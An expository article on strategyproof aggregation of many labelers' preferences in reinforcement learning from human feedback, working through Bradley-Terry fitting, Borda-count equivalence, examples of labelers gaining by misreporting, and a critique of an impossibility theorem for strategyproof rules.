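# Strategyproof aggregation of many people's feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback

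## How many people's feedback becomes one policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A person who supplies these judgments, usually called a labeler, sees two outputs produced for the same request and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and adjusts the system to produce more outputs like the ones labelers picked. RLHF has become the standard approach to aligning AI systems with human preferences (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*).

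Some labelers prefer blunt answers and others prefer cautious ones, but training produces a single system, so it settles their disagreement somehow, even if nobody planned how. For this reason, Ge, Halpern and colleagues argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that learning from comparisons falls largely within social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The theory is best known for its work on elections, where a voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating her preferences. A labeler who cares how the finished system behaves may be able to do the same. A procedure is called strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

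*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing RLHF algorithms are not strategyproof and proposes a median-based rule that is approximately strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary training, at least in a limiting case. Both papers start from nearly the same mathematical model of labelers and their preferences.

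### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose that each output a to a request s has a reward r(s, a) for a given labeler, a number measuring how good she finds it. The Bradley–Terry model links these rewards to her choices:

P(she picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(s, A) − r(s, B))))

The labeler's probability of picking A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, she picks at random. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so she picks A 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%. A labeler who prefers A and answers honestly will therefore still sometimes pick B, so no single answer can show that she lied.

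The developer sees only the choices and must infer the rewards from them, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. If a labeler judges the same pair 100 times and picks A 73 times, the best-fitting gap between the two outputs' rewards is ln(73/27), or 0.99. With many different pairs, no simple formula gives the rewards, so a computer searches for the reward function that maximises the total log-probability of the recorded answers. The resulting reward model can score outputs that no labeler saw.

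In practice the reward model is a large neural network, about which it is hard to prove anything. Both papers therefore assume linear rewards. Each output has a list of d features, written φ(s, a), and each labeler i has a list of d weights, written θᵢ. Her reward is the sum of features times weights:

rᵢ(s, a) = θᵢ · φ(s, a)

Suppose the two features are detail and warnings. A labeler with weights (2, −1) likes detail and dislikes warnings. An output with features (0.9, 0.4) is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4 to her, and one with features (0.3, 0.2) is worth 0.4. The gap is 1, so she again prefers the first output with probability 73%. The theory represents this labeler entirely by the vector (2, −1).

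The vector's direction represents what the labeler likes, and its length represents her decisiveness, or how consistently she picks the output she prefers. Tripling both weights raises the gap to 3, so she picks the better output 95% of the time. Because the Bradley–Terry model has no separate parameter for strength of feeling, it treats a labeler who answers consistently as one who cares a great deal, even though she may only be careful.

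Linearity is less restrictive than it sounds. For someone who likes medium-length answers, the reward can be linear in length and length squared, though not in length alone. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that adding such features leaves their results unchanged. They concede that the guarantees hold only for an approximation if the features leave out something people care about or if training alters the features.

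### From a reward to a policy

A policy is the rule the trained system uses to choose its outputs. For each request, it assigns a probability to each possible output. Developers usually avoid a policy that always produces the output the reward model scores highest, because the reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those that labelers compared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem in learning from a fixed dataset, where the new policy makes choices that the data never covered and the estimated values of those choices are pure extrapolation.

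The common remedy is a penalty for departing from the starting model, the system as it was before this stage of training. The developer maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of the distance between the new policy and the starting one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). This problem has an exact solution:

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability for the output, and Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all possible outputs. Dividing by Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward.

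The number β sets how much the reward counts. Suppose that only two outputs are possible, that the starting model produces them equally often, and that the reward gap is 1. With β = 10, the better output's share rises from 50% to 52%. With β = 1, it rises to 73%, which is also how often the labeler chooses that output, because the two formulas coincide when the starting probabilities are equal. With β = 0.1, it exceeds 99.9%. As β shrinks, the policy gets closer to always choosing the highest-scored output that the starting model could produce. When β is larger, unequal starting probabilities can keep the better output's share low. If the starting model produces the better output only 10% of the time, β = 1 raises its share to just 23%.

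The same setup covers longer tasks. Researchers call a request followed by one answer a contextual bandit. When the system takes several steps, each affecting the next, they call the setting a Markov decision process, and labelers compare whole sequences of steps instead of single answers. The results of Kleine Buening and colleagues apply to both settings.

### One reward for everybody or one for each

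So far we have considered only one labeler. When k labelers each supply n comparisons, the developer can use pooled fitting, which fits a single weight vector to all k × n comparisons and ignores who gave which answer. Or the developer can fit a separate vector to each labeler's comparisons and then combine the k vectors by an explicit rule, such as an average or a median.

Fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons can produce a different ranking than averaging the labelers' rewards. Suppose three labelers compare A with B, and B is worth 0 to each of them. A is worth 4 to the first labeler and −1.5 to each of the others. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first picks A 98% of the time, and the other two each pick it 18% of the time. If the pooled data contain equal numbers of comparisons from each labeler, A wins about 45% of them. The reward gap (A minus B) that best fits this win rate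 is −0.20, so the pooled reward model ranks B above A. The average of the three true gaps is (4 − 1.5 − 1.5)/3, or +0.33, which favors A. Given enough data, fitting a separate model to each labeler would recover the three gaps and therefore their average.

The fit correctly reproduces the frequencies in the pooled data. The discrepancy arises because a labeler can pick A at most 100% of the time, however much she prefers it, so a strong preference raises A's frequency only slightly more than a fairly strong one does.

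Fitting a separate vector for each person requires the developer to record who gave each answer. The individual estimates are also noisier, because each vector is fitted to n comparisons, while the pooled one is fitted to k × n. Separate fitting is feasible at a moderate scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a vector for each of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model responses, after reducing each response to 15 interpretable features. They say they used 15 features to simplify the exposition, and do not claim that so few would be enough in practice.

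### Measuring what the labelers get

To say that one way of combining labelers is better than another, the theory needs a standard. Write Jᵢ(π) for the reward that labeler i gets on average, by her true weights, from the outputs of policy π. Social welfare is the average over labelers:

W(π) = (J₁(π) + … + Jₖ(π)) / k

Because rewards are linear, this equals the reward of π for one imaginary labeler whose weights are the average of everyone's. A planner who knew all the true weights could therefore average them and choose π*, the best policy for that average.

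Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up utilities with a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi (1955). If a social ranking obeys the standard axioms for choice under risk, and ranks two options equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them, then it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so using equal weights is a further choice. It also does not establish that a unit of reward is worth the same for every labeler. In the example with three labelers, A wins because the first labeler's answers are so consistent, and it is debatable whether consistency should have that much influence.

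Two common measures of a policy's shortfall are suboptimality, the difference W(π*) − W(π), and the approximation ratio, the quotient W(π)/W(π*). The ratio makes sense when W(π*) is positive, and a ratio of 1 means the policy is optimal. In the example, the best policy always produces A and yields welfare of 0.33. The policy from the pooled reward, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, produces A 45% of the time and yields welfare of 0.15. Its suboptimality is 0.18 and its approximation ratio is 0.45. As β shrinks, this policy approaches always producing B, and its welfare and ratio fall to 0.

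The ratio depends on where the welfare scale starts, so a bound on it is informative only together with that zero point. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at the welfare of a coin toss between the two outputs. On that scale, the same pooled policy with β = 1 has slightly negative welfare and a ratio of about −0.10, while its suboptimality is still 0.18.

### What it means for lying not to pay

Let F be the whole procedure that turns everyone's data into a policy. Let Dᵢ be the data labeler i produces when she answers by her true weights, D̃ᵢ the data she produces when she answers by some false weights, and D₋ᵢ the data of all the others. The procedure is ε-strategyproof if, for every labeler, every choice of false weights and every possible D₋ᵢ,

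E[Jᵢ(F(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] ≤ E[Jᵢ(F(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ))] + ε

E is the average over the randomness in her own answers. She judges both policies by her true weights, so ε is the most reward she can gain by lying. If the inequality holds with ε = 0, the procedure is strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, which holds with high probability, for rules that learn from a finite sample.

Averaging separately fitted vectors fails the test. If the second labeler in the example answers as though A were worth −5.5 to her, the average gap drops from +0.33 to −1. A policy that always picks the highest-scored output then switches from A to B, which leaves her 1.5 better off.

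The definition is demanding because it must hold for every possible D₋ᵢ. Under a strategyproof rule, a labeler does not have to guess what the others will report, or whether they are honest, because telling the truth is at least as good for her in every case. However, the definition covers only one labeler changing her answers alone, so a group might still gain by lying together. A rule that ignores all the data also satisfies the definition. Wojtowicz and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring unanimity as well, which means that when all labelers have the same preferences, the rule must deliver what is best by those preferences.

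Kleine Buening and colleagues study a labeler who knows exactly what she wants and would lie to steer the policy toward it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, by Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, studies a different problem, in which annotators decide how much effort to put in as well as whether to answer truthfully.

They also restrict how a labeler may lie. She must first choose a false weight vector, and her answers are then drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the false weights in place of her true ones. She may not flip individual answers afterward, because some flips would only correct bad luck, and the definition would count that correction as manipulation. Suppose an honest labeler with a true gap of 1 judges a pair 100 times and, by chance, picks A only 65 times, which gives a fitted gap of 0.62. Flipping eight answers would bring the count to 73 and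 the fitted gap back to about 1. She would have altered her data, and perhaps gained by it, but the altered data would reflect her preferences more accurately. When she has to choose the vector first, the definition compares two sets of preferences she might act on, and chance affects both in the same way.

The restriction is also needed for the statistical analysis. When a labeler's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some vector, whether or not it is the labeler's true one, maximum likelihood recovers that vector with an error that shrinks as n grows, and the proofs can treat the labeler as having reported it. If labelers could flip answers at will, their answers might not fit any vector, and the usual error bounds would no longer apply.

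The annotator can still misreport her preferences in many ways, such as by reversing the sign of a weight or by multiplying all her weights by a hundred, which makes her answers almost perfectly consistent. But she cannot lie about a few chosen comparisons and answer the rest honestly unless some feature distinguishes those comparisons from the others, although a real annotator with an agenda might well prefer to lie that way.

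## The case that standard reward fitting can be manipulated

### Pooled fitting as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled fitting gives one output a higher reward than another exactly when the first has a higher Borda count. Borda count is a well-known voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places lower. For an output, the Borda count is the average probability that a labeler prefers it to another output.

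This follows from how maximum likelihood works. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each output as the output actually had. If labelers judge every pair equally often, the predicted wins of A are proportional to

Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(X))))

with one term for each rival X. Every term grows with r(A), so an output with more wins must have a higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large rewards, because the best fit would otherwise push the reward of an output that never wins toward minus infinity. The penalty does not change the ranking.

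The theorem assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, collects unlimited comparisons and lets the reward function take any form. The fitted reward may depart from the Borda count if the model is linear with few features, or if some pairs appear in the dataset far more often than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result in a simulation where the outputs were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an output's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upward, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a variable hidden from the reward model. The output 1 has the highest average utility but wins only about 55% of its comparisons, while an output just below 0.8 wins about 90%. Ordinary preference learning produced rewards that closely followed the win rates rather than the average utilities. Nobody lied in this simulation, so it supports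 the Borda theorem but doesn't show what people could achieve by lying.

Later surveys and teaching material treat the result as established. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) calls the Borda count the most notable voting rule that developers adopt unintentionally. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* connects it to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains the system on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

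The Borda count depends on where each labeler ranks an output, not on how much she likes it. Each labeler in effect adds to an output's count the share of other outputs she ranks below it. She can therefore lower an output's count by claiming to prefer others to it, including ones she dislikes. This incentive to misreport is well known in voting theory, and Siththaranjan and colleagues take it from there without offering a new proof.

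### A false ranking that wins

Suppose five labelers judge three outputs, A, B and C. Each compares every pair once and picks the output she prefers. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A beats B 3 to 2, and both beat C 5 to 0.

The two who favor B can do better by claiming the order B, C, A. They still pick B over A, but they now also pick C over A, so A has two fewer wins.

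| Output | Wins, all honest | Wins, one liar | Wins, two liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

B ranks first even though three of the five labelers prefer A to B and said so. With a negligible penalty on large rewards, the fitted reward of A is about 0.41 above that of B when everyone is honest, and about 0.31 below it after the two labelers lie. The reward model then predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although B won only 40% of those comparisons. Because the model gives each output a single number, it cannot reproduce both A's win over B and A's losses to C, and the best fit puts A below B. A system that always produces the highest-scored output would switch from A to B, while one that follows the scores more loosely would change less.

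Strategyproofness covers the case of a labeler who lies alone, and here she can only force a tie between A and B. She still gains if the developer breaks ties by a coin toss, since A would have won for certain if she had been honest. Adding a fourth output D, which all five labelers truly rank last, lets her make B win outright. Honest answers give A 13 wins and B 12. If one of the two labelers who favor B claims the order B, C, D, A, then A falls to 11 wins while B stays at 12.

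With more outputs, a liar can take more wins from A, while A's lead under honest feedback stays the same because it comes only from the direct comparison with B. A larger group of labelers makes manipulation harder. With 500 labelers in the same proportions and three outputs, A leads by 100 wins and each liar removes one, so 101 people would have to lie. A single liar could overturn that lead only if there were at least 103 outputs and she compared A with all the others.

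Whether the manipulation works also depends on which pairs the developer asks labelers to compare. If they compare only A with B, A wins 3 to 2 regardless of how anyone ranks C, so the false ranking has no effect.

### Overstating a preference

The labelers in the five-person example always pick what they prefer. When labelers instead choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, one of them can also gain by answering more consistently than she honestly would. Suppose one labeler values A above B by 4, and two others value B above A by 0.5 each. The first picks A 98% of the time and the others each pick it 38% of the time, so with equal numbers of comparisons A wins 58% overall, and pooled fitting ranks it first. If one of the two who prefer B never picks A, A's share falls to 45% and B ranks first. If the system always produces the top-scored output, the labeler who lied gains 0.5, while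 the average reward across the three falls by 1.

Pooled fitting limits this tactic to taking from A the 38% she would honestly have given it. Fitting a separate reward to each labeler removes that limit, because a labeler who never picks A can then appear to dislike it enormously. Researchers have proposed such methods to treat diverse preferences better, but these methods can also be manipulated.

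### Two methods for diverse preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues give counterexamples to two methods from 2024. Pessimistic Social Welfare, by Zhong and colleagues, searches for the policy with the highest social welfare under cautious estimates of the labelers' rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, searches for the policy under which the worst-off labeler does best.

Both counterexamples assume that the developer has enough data to learn every reported weight vector exactly. The caution in Pessimistic Social Welfare then has no effect, and the method maximises the total of the reported rewards. For MaxMin-RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues also leave out the penalty for departing from the starting model, which they say only complicates the notation.

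The two outputs are A, with features (1/2, 1/2), and B, with features (3/4, 0). One labeler cares only about the first feature, so her true weights are (1, 0), but she falsely reports (1, −1), as if she disliked the second feature. The other labeler is honest, with weights (0, 1) in the example against Pessimistic Social Welfare and (1/2, 1/2) in the one against MaxMin-RLHF.

| Reward to | A | B |
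|---|---|---|
| Liar, true weights | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Liar, reported weights | 0 | 3/4 |
| Honest labeler, Pessimistic Social Welfare example | 1/2 | 0 |
| Honest labeler, MaxMin-RLHF example | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, honest reports give A a total of 1 and B a total of 3/4, so the method chooses A. The false report cuts A's total to 1/2 and leaves B's at 3/4, so the method chooses B. This raises the liar's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4, but lowers the honest labeler's from 1/2 to 0 and average welfare from 1/2 to 3/8. A smaller exaggeration would also have worked, since any reported second weight below −1/2 is enough.

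MaxMin-RLHF chooses the output whose lowest reward across labelers is highest. If both labelers are honest, the lowest reward is 1/2 under A and 3/8 under B, so the method chooses A. The lie reduces the lowest reported reward under A to 0, so the method chooses B and the liar again gains 1/4. The lie works because the method is designed to protect the person an output would hurt most, and the liar pretends to be that person under A.

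This second calculation lets the method choose only A or only B. If the policy could mix the two, the same lie would make it produce B with probability 4/7, where both reported rewards equal 3/7. The liar would still gain, but only 1/7. Reporting (1, −3) would raise the probability of B to 4/5 and her gain to 1/5.

### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case, involving a feature that nobody values, in which one labeler's lie destroys most of the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise deliver. The case matters because a procedure open to manipulation could still produce good policies if every profitable lie did little harm.

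Suppose there are five labelers, and no weight vector or feature vector is longer than 1. The liar's true weights are (0, 1, 0), and the other four labelers each have weights (1/4, 0, 0). A small adjustable number, set here to 0.1, determines how much the liar can gain. With this value, output A has features (0.990, 0, 0) and output B has (0, 0.1, 0.995). The third feature has zero weight for everyone.

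A is worth about 0.247 to each of the four honest labelers and nothing to the liar, for a total of 0.99. B is worth 0.1 to the liar and nothing to anyone else. When everyone reports honestly, the method chooses A. The liar then reports the weights (0, 0, 1), claiming to care only about the third feature. This raises the reported total for B to 0.995, just above A's 0.990, so the method switches to B. The liar gains 0.1, while total true welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

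The lie does not have to look extreme. If the labelers compared A and B directly, the liar would pick B 52% of the time under her true weights and 73% of the time under her false ones. Each of the four honest labelers would pick A only 56% of the time, a preference so weak that together they barely outweigh one moderately decisive person.

The proof measures welfare as the sum of the labelers' utilities, but the paper defines it as their average. After dividing by the five labelers, average welfare in the example falls from about 0.198 to 0.02. The approximation ratio is about 0.10 with either measure, and shrinking the liar's gain can make it arbitrarily small. But the welfare loss is 0.89 when utilities are summed and only 0.18 when they are averaged. The proposition states that the optimal policy's welfare is close to the maximum length of a weight vector times the maximum length of a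 feature vector, which is 1 here. Under the paper's definition, the optimum in this example is only about a fifth of that.

In a large group, one liar can lower average welfare only slightly. When her lie changes the outcome, the other labelers' combined loss cannot exceed the advantage she falsely claims for the new output, because otherwise the method would not have switched. With all vectors limited to length 1, she can claim an advantage of at most 2. She gains from the switch, so average welfare falls by at most 2/k, where k is the number of labelers, or 0.002 with 1,000 labelers. One liar can still destroy nearly all the available welfare, but only when there was little average welfare to begin with.

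The limit disappears if a labeler may report weights longer than anyone's true weights. Suppose the four honest labelers have weights (1, 0, 0), so that A is worth 0.99 to each, and the liar reports (0, 0, 4). The reported totals are 3.96 for A and 3.98 for B, so the method chooses B, and average welfare falls from 0.79 to 0.02. A labeler can produce such a report by answering very consistently, so the harm she can do depends on whether the developer caps the length of fitted vectors, and at what length. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim in their published abstract that one strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". In their preprint's example, this is true of the ratio, but it is true of the average loss only if labelers may report these longer weights.

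### What the liar has to know

One case where a labeler gains by lying is enough to show that a method is not strategyproof. However, these examples do not show how often labelers could gain, because the preferences and outputs in each were chosen to make the lie work. Estimating how often would require real labelers' preferences and the procedure that turns them into a policy.

The examples also assume that the liar knows exactly what everyone else will report. In the five-person election, the two who favor B succeed because the other three are honest. If those three also lie and claim the order A, C, B, then A again finishes first with 6 wins, and C, which all five like least, gets 5 wins to B's 4.

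A labeler who lies can end up worse off than if she had been honest, because she may misjudge the other labelers. This can happen in the example against Pessimistic Social Welfare if we add an output C with features (1/4, −1). When the honest labeler's weights are (0, 1), the false report (1, −1) still moves the choice from A to B and gains the liar 1/4. But if the honest labeler cares much less about the second feature and has weights (0, 0.1), honest reports would already select B, the liar's best outcome. If she lies, B's total remains 0.75, but C's rises to 1.15, because she has claimed to dislike the second feature and C has a negative amount of it. The method then chooses C, which is worth only 1/4 to her, 1/2 less than she would have gotten from B. A labeler who sees only her own comparisons cannot tell which of the two cases she is in.

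## The welfare limit on every strategyproof rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that no method, including Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, can both remove the incentive to lie and serve the labelers well in every case. Theorem 3.5 of their preprint states that any strategyproof rule with k labelers has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k, in cases where the best possible average welfare is about 1. It follows (Corollary 3.6) that in the worst case a strategyproof rule delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, or 1% with 100 labelers. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the bound holds even if the developer knows every reported weight vector exactly.

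The proof turns a training rule into a voting rule and then applies two theorems about elections from the 1970s.

### What the voting theorems rule out

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It states that every rule that picks one option from voters' rankings without using chance is open to manipulation, unless it has a dictator, who always gets her first choice among the possible outcomes, or has at most two possible outcomes. With two outcomes, majority voting is safe from manipulation because a voter can lie only by voting for the option she likes less, which never helps her.

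Allowing chance adds only a limited range of strategyproof rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that use the rankings to give each option a probability. He proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral rules, under which only one voter's ballot counts, and duple rules, which always choose from the same two options. For example, the organizers could pick one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, or toss a coin to decide which of these procedures to use. Gibbard calls these examples unattractive, and his theorem implies that every other strategyproof rule of this kind resembles them.

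A unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) give the example of tossing a coin between one voter's top two options. She cannot gain by lying, but half the time she gets her second choice. Gibbard shows that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule that never picks an option everybody ranks below some other one must be a mixture of dictatorships. The coin toss violates that condition when all the voters have the same first and second choices.

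A ranking does not determine how a voter compares lotteries. A voter who ranks X above Y and Y above Z prefers a certain Y to a coin toss between X and Z if she values Y nearly as much as X, but prefers the coin toss if she values Y barely more than Z. Gibbard therefore counts a rule as strategyproof only if no voter can gain by lying, whatever utilities fit her true ranking.

### From a training rule to a voting rule

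Suppose there is one request with m possible outputs, and each output has its own feature, equal to 1 for that output and 0 for the others. A labeler's weights are then her rewards for the m outputs, so she can rank them in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each ranking one fixed weight vector. The first choice gets 1, the second gets 1 − δ for a tiny positive δ, and the rest get small multiples of δ, down to 0 for the last.

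Organizers can use the training rule to hold an election by converting each ballot into its weight vector, giving the rule these vectors as reported preferences, and electing the output that the policy produces. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, a labeler with the matching weights could gain by reporting false weights, so the voting rule is strategyproof whenever the training rule is.

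Suppose first that the policy always produces the same output, chosen from at least four. If two outputs could never win, all the voters might rank those two at the top, and the rule would pick something worth almost nothing to anyone. A rule that avoids this can exclude at most one output, so it has at least three possible outcomes. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule with that many possible outcomes must have a dictator. The dictator's favorite may be everyone else's last choice, while everyone else's favorite is the dictator's second choice. With k voters, the rule then yields average welfare of about 1/k, although the other voters' favorite would have yielded nearly 1.

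This argument is sound for policies that always produce the same output. A labeler comparing two such policies needs only her ranking of the outputs, so it does not matter that the conversion uses just one weight vector for each ranking.

### Four labelers and a shared second choice

Choosing the dictator at random can fail to limit the damage, as in the next example, where every labeler would be about equally bad as dictator. Each of the four labelers has a different favorite among the outputs A to D, and all of them rank E second. With δ = 0.01, the weights are as follows.

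| Output | Labeler 1 | Labeler 2 | Labeler 3 | Labeler 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.265 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.255 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A dictator picks her own favorite, so average welfare is about 0.26 whoever she is, and choosing the dictator by lottery among the four labelers does no better. Always producing E would give 0.99. Each labeler would lose only 0.01 by accepting E instead of her favorite, but a dictator has no reason to accept that loss. As δ shrinks, the ratio of average welfare under a dictator to average welfare under E approaches 1/4. With k labelers and k private favorites, it approaches 1/k.

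### Policies that involve chance

A policy trained with a penalty for departing from the starting model assigns some probability to many outputs. Even a policy that always produces the same output depends on labelers' answers, which are partly random when the data are finite. The theorem therefore has limited use unless it also covers lotteries.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof to lotteries by treating every strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules. But Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule in the mixture, not only dictatorships. In the example, if the developer draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin to choose between her top two outputs, the system produces E half the time, and average welfare is about 0.62 instead of 0.26.

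A larger example fixes this step. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that under a strategyproof unilateral rule that treats all options alike, an option the voter ranks below r others wins with probability at most 1/(r + 1). Otherwise it would be more likely to win than some option she prefers, and she could gain by swapping the two on her ballot. Suppose each of the four labelers has nine private favorites and ranks the shared output tenth, with all ten worth nearly 1 to her. A unilateral rule then produces the shared output at most 10% of the time, and a duple rule that draws its pair at random from the 37 outputs produces it even less often. Average welfare is at most about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.33, and adding more private favorites lowers this bound toward 0.25. Assuming that the rule treats outputs alike loses no generality, since the developer can shuffle their names before applying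 any rule without lowering its worst-case ratio.

Converting rankings to weights causes a more serious difficulty. It guarantees that labelers cannot gain by lying, but only those whose utilities match the weights assigned to their rankings, while Gibbard's theorem requires this for all utilities that fit the rankings. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* treats the weaker requirement as a separate property, which applies only to voters whose utilities belong to a given set.

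A rule with this weaker property can still achieve high welfare. Take the four labelers again, but with δ = 0.0001, so that each labeler values the five outputs, from first to last in her ranking, at 1, 0.9999, 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0. With probability 90%, the developer picks the output that appears in the most labelers' top twos, breaking ties in a fixed order. Otherwise, the developer draws one labeler at random and picks an output from her ranking, with probabilities of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 from top to bottom.

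A labeler can gain at most 0.0002 in the vote by listing different outputs as her top two. The lie may make her first choice win instead of her second, or replace one output she values at almost nothing with another, but it can't make either of her true top two win when an output outside them would otherwise have won. She loses about 0.0017 in the random draw from the same lie, because it makes an output she values at about 1 less likely. If she reorders her list without changing the top two, the vote is unaffected and she loses a little in the draw. Honesty is therefore best for every labeler with these weights, yet average welfare in the example is about 0.94. A labeler who valued her second choice at only 0.5 could gain by dropping it from her top two in a close vote, so the rule is not strategyproof in Gibbard's sense.

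A strategyproof training rule must work for that labeler too, so the example does not refute the theorem, but it does show that the preprint's proof uses too little of what strategyproofness requires. The proof also cannot simply rely on Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), which Kleine Buening and colleagues cite for this step. Gibbard's theorem assumes that each player has finitely many strategies, whereas a labeler can report any of infinitely many weight vectors. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that Gibbard's proof depends on this assumption. They say that characterizing the strategyproof rules that use strength of preference is an open problem.

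Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also show that strategyproof rules can guarantee more welfare if they use more than voters' rankings. With three options and many voters, no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than 0.641 of the best possible welfare. A rule that draws one voter at random, and sometimes takes into account how much she values her second choice, guarantees more than 0.660. For strategyproof rules in general, the lowest upper bound they prove is 0.94. If the preprint's argument held for all lotteries, it would lower that bound to nearly 1/k whenever there were enough options. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen scale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as the preprint's weights do, so scaling does not explain the difference between the bounds.

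### A simpler argument for the ratio

Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim in their published abstract that any strategyproof algorithm must perform k times worse than the optimal policy in the worst case. This is true in their model even for lotteries, because labelers' weight vectors can differ in length.

Suppose there are four outputs, and each of four labelers has a different favorite, which she values at 0.01, and values nothing else. The probabilities of the four favorites add up to 1, so at least one labeler's favorite has a probability of 25% or less. Now suppose this labeler values her favorite at 1 instead. At either value, she wants only to make her favorite as likely as possible. If reporting 1 raised its probability, she would have had a reason to report 1 when the true value was 0.01. A strategyproof rule doesn't allow this, so the probability stays at 25% or less.

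Average welfare is then at most (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.01)/4, or about 0.064, while always producing this labeler's favorite would give 0.25. As the other labelers' rewards shrink toward zero, the ratio of the first figure to the second approaches 1/4. The same reasoning gives 1/k for k labelers, whether or not the rule uses strength of preference.

However, this argument assumes that labelers with longer weight vectors care more, so it no longer works if every labeler's rewards run from 0 to 1. It also proves a smaller loss, since the best achievable average was only 0.25. The preprint's argument proves the larger loss, (k − 1)/k, for policies that always produce one output. With the enlarged example, that loss also holds for lotteries based only on rankings.

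### What the theorem leaves open

The bound describes the worst case, so losses on real preference data could be much smaller. It also requires the number of outputs to grow with the number of labelers. Choosing uniformly among m outputs is strategyproof because it ignores the labelers, and it guarantees at least 1/m of the best welfare if no reward is negative. With five outputs and 1,000 labelers, that is a fifth rather than a thousandth. When m is large, a rule by Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen guarantees more, at least 0.37/m^(3/4) for any number of voters. It picks a random option three-quarters of the time, and otherwise picks at random from the top √m options of one randomly drawn voter. But a language model can produce far more outputs than there are labelers, so guarantees that shrink with m are of little use there.

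The theorem does not apply to rules that let a labeler gain a small amount by lying. Suppose 1,000 labelers report rewards between 0 and 1 for 1,001 outputs. The developer averages the reports and applies the penalized training formula with β = 0.02 and equal starting probabilities. One labeler can change an output's average by at most 0.001, which changes its probability by a factor of at most e^0.1. If true rewards also lie between 0 and 1, no labeler can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most β ln(1,001), or about 0.14. Requiring exact strategyproofness could reduce average welfare to a thousandth of the best possible.

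The conclusion can also change if some rankings cannot occur. Even with few features, though, every ranking may be possible. Three features are enough for labelers to rank four outputs in any order if the outputs' feature vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the argument for deterministic policies needs only four outputs. The Stanford chapter covers a stronger restriction, single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her ideal point. Under this restriction, some strategyproof rules never pick an option when everyone prefers another.

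Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that a policy can set the expected level of each feature independently of the others. This assumption doesn't hold for the outputs in their impossibility proof, because each output is its own feature and making one more likely makes the others less likely.

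## The case for a median rule

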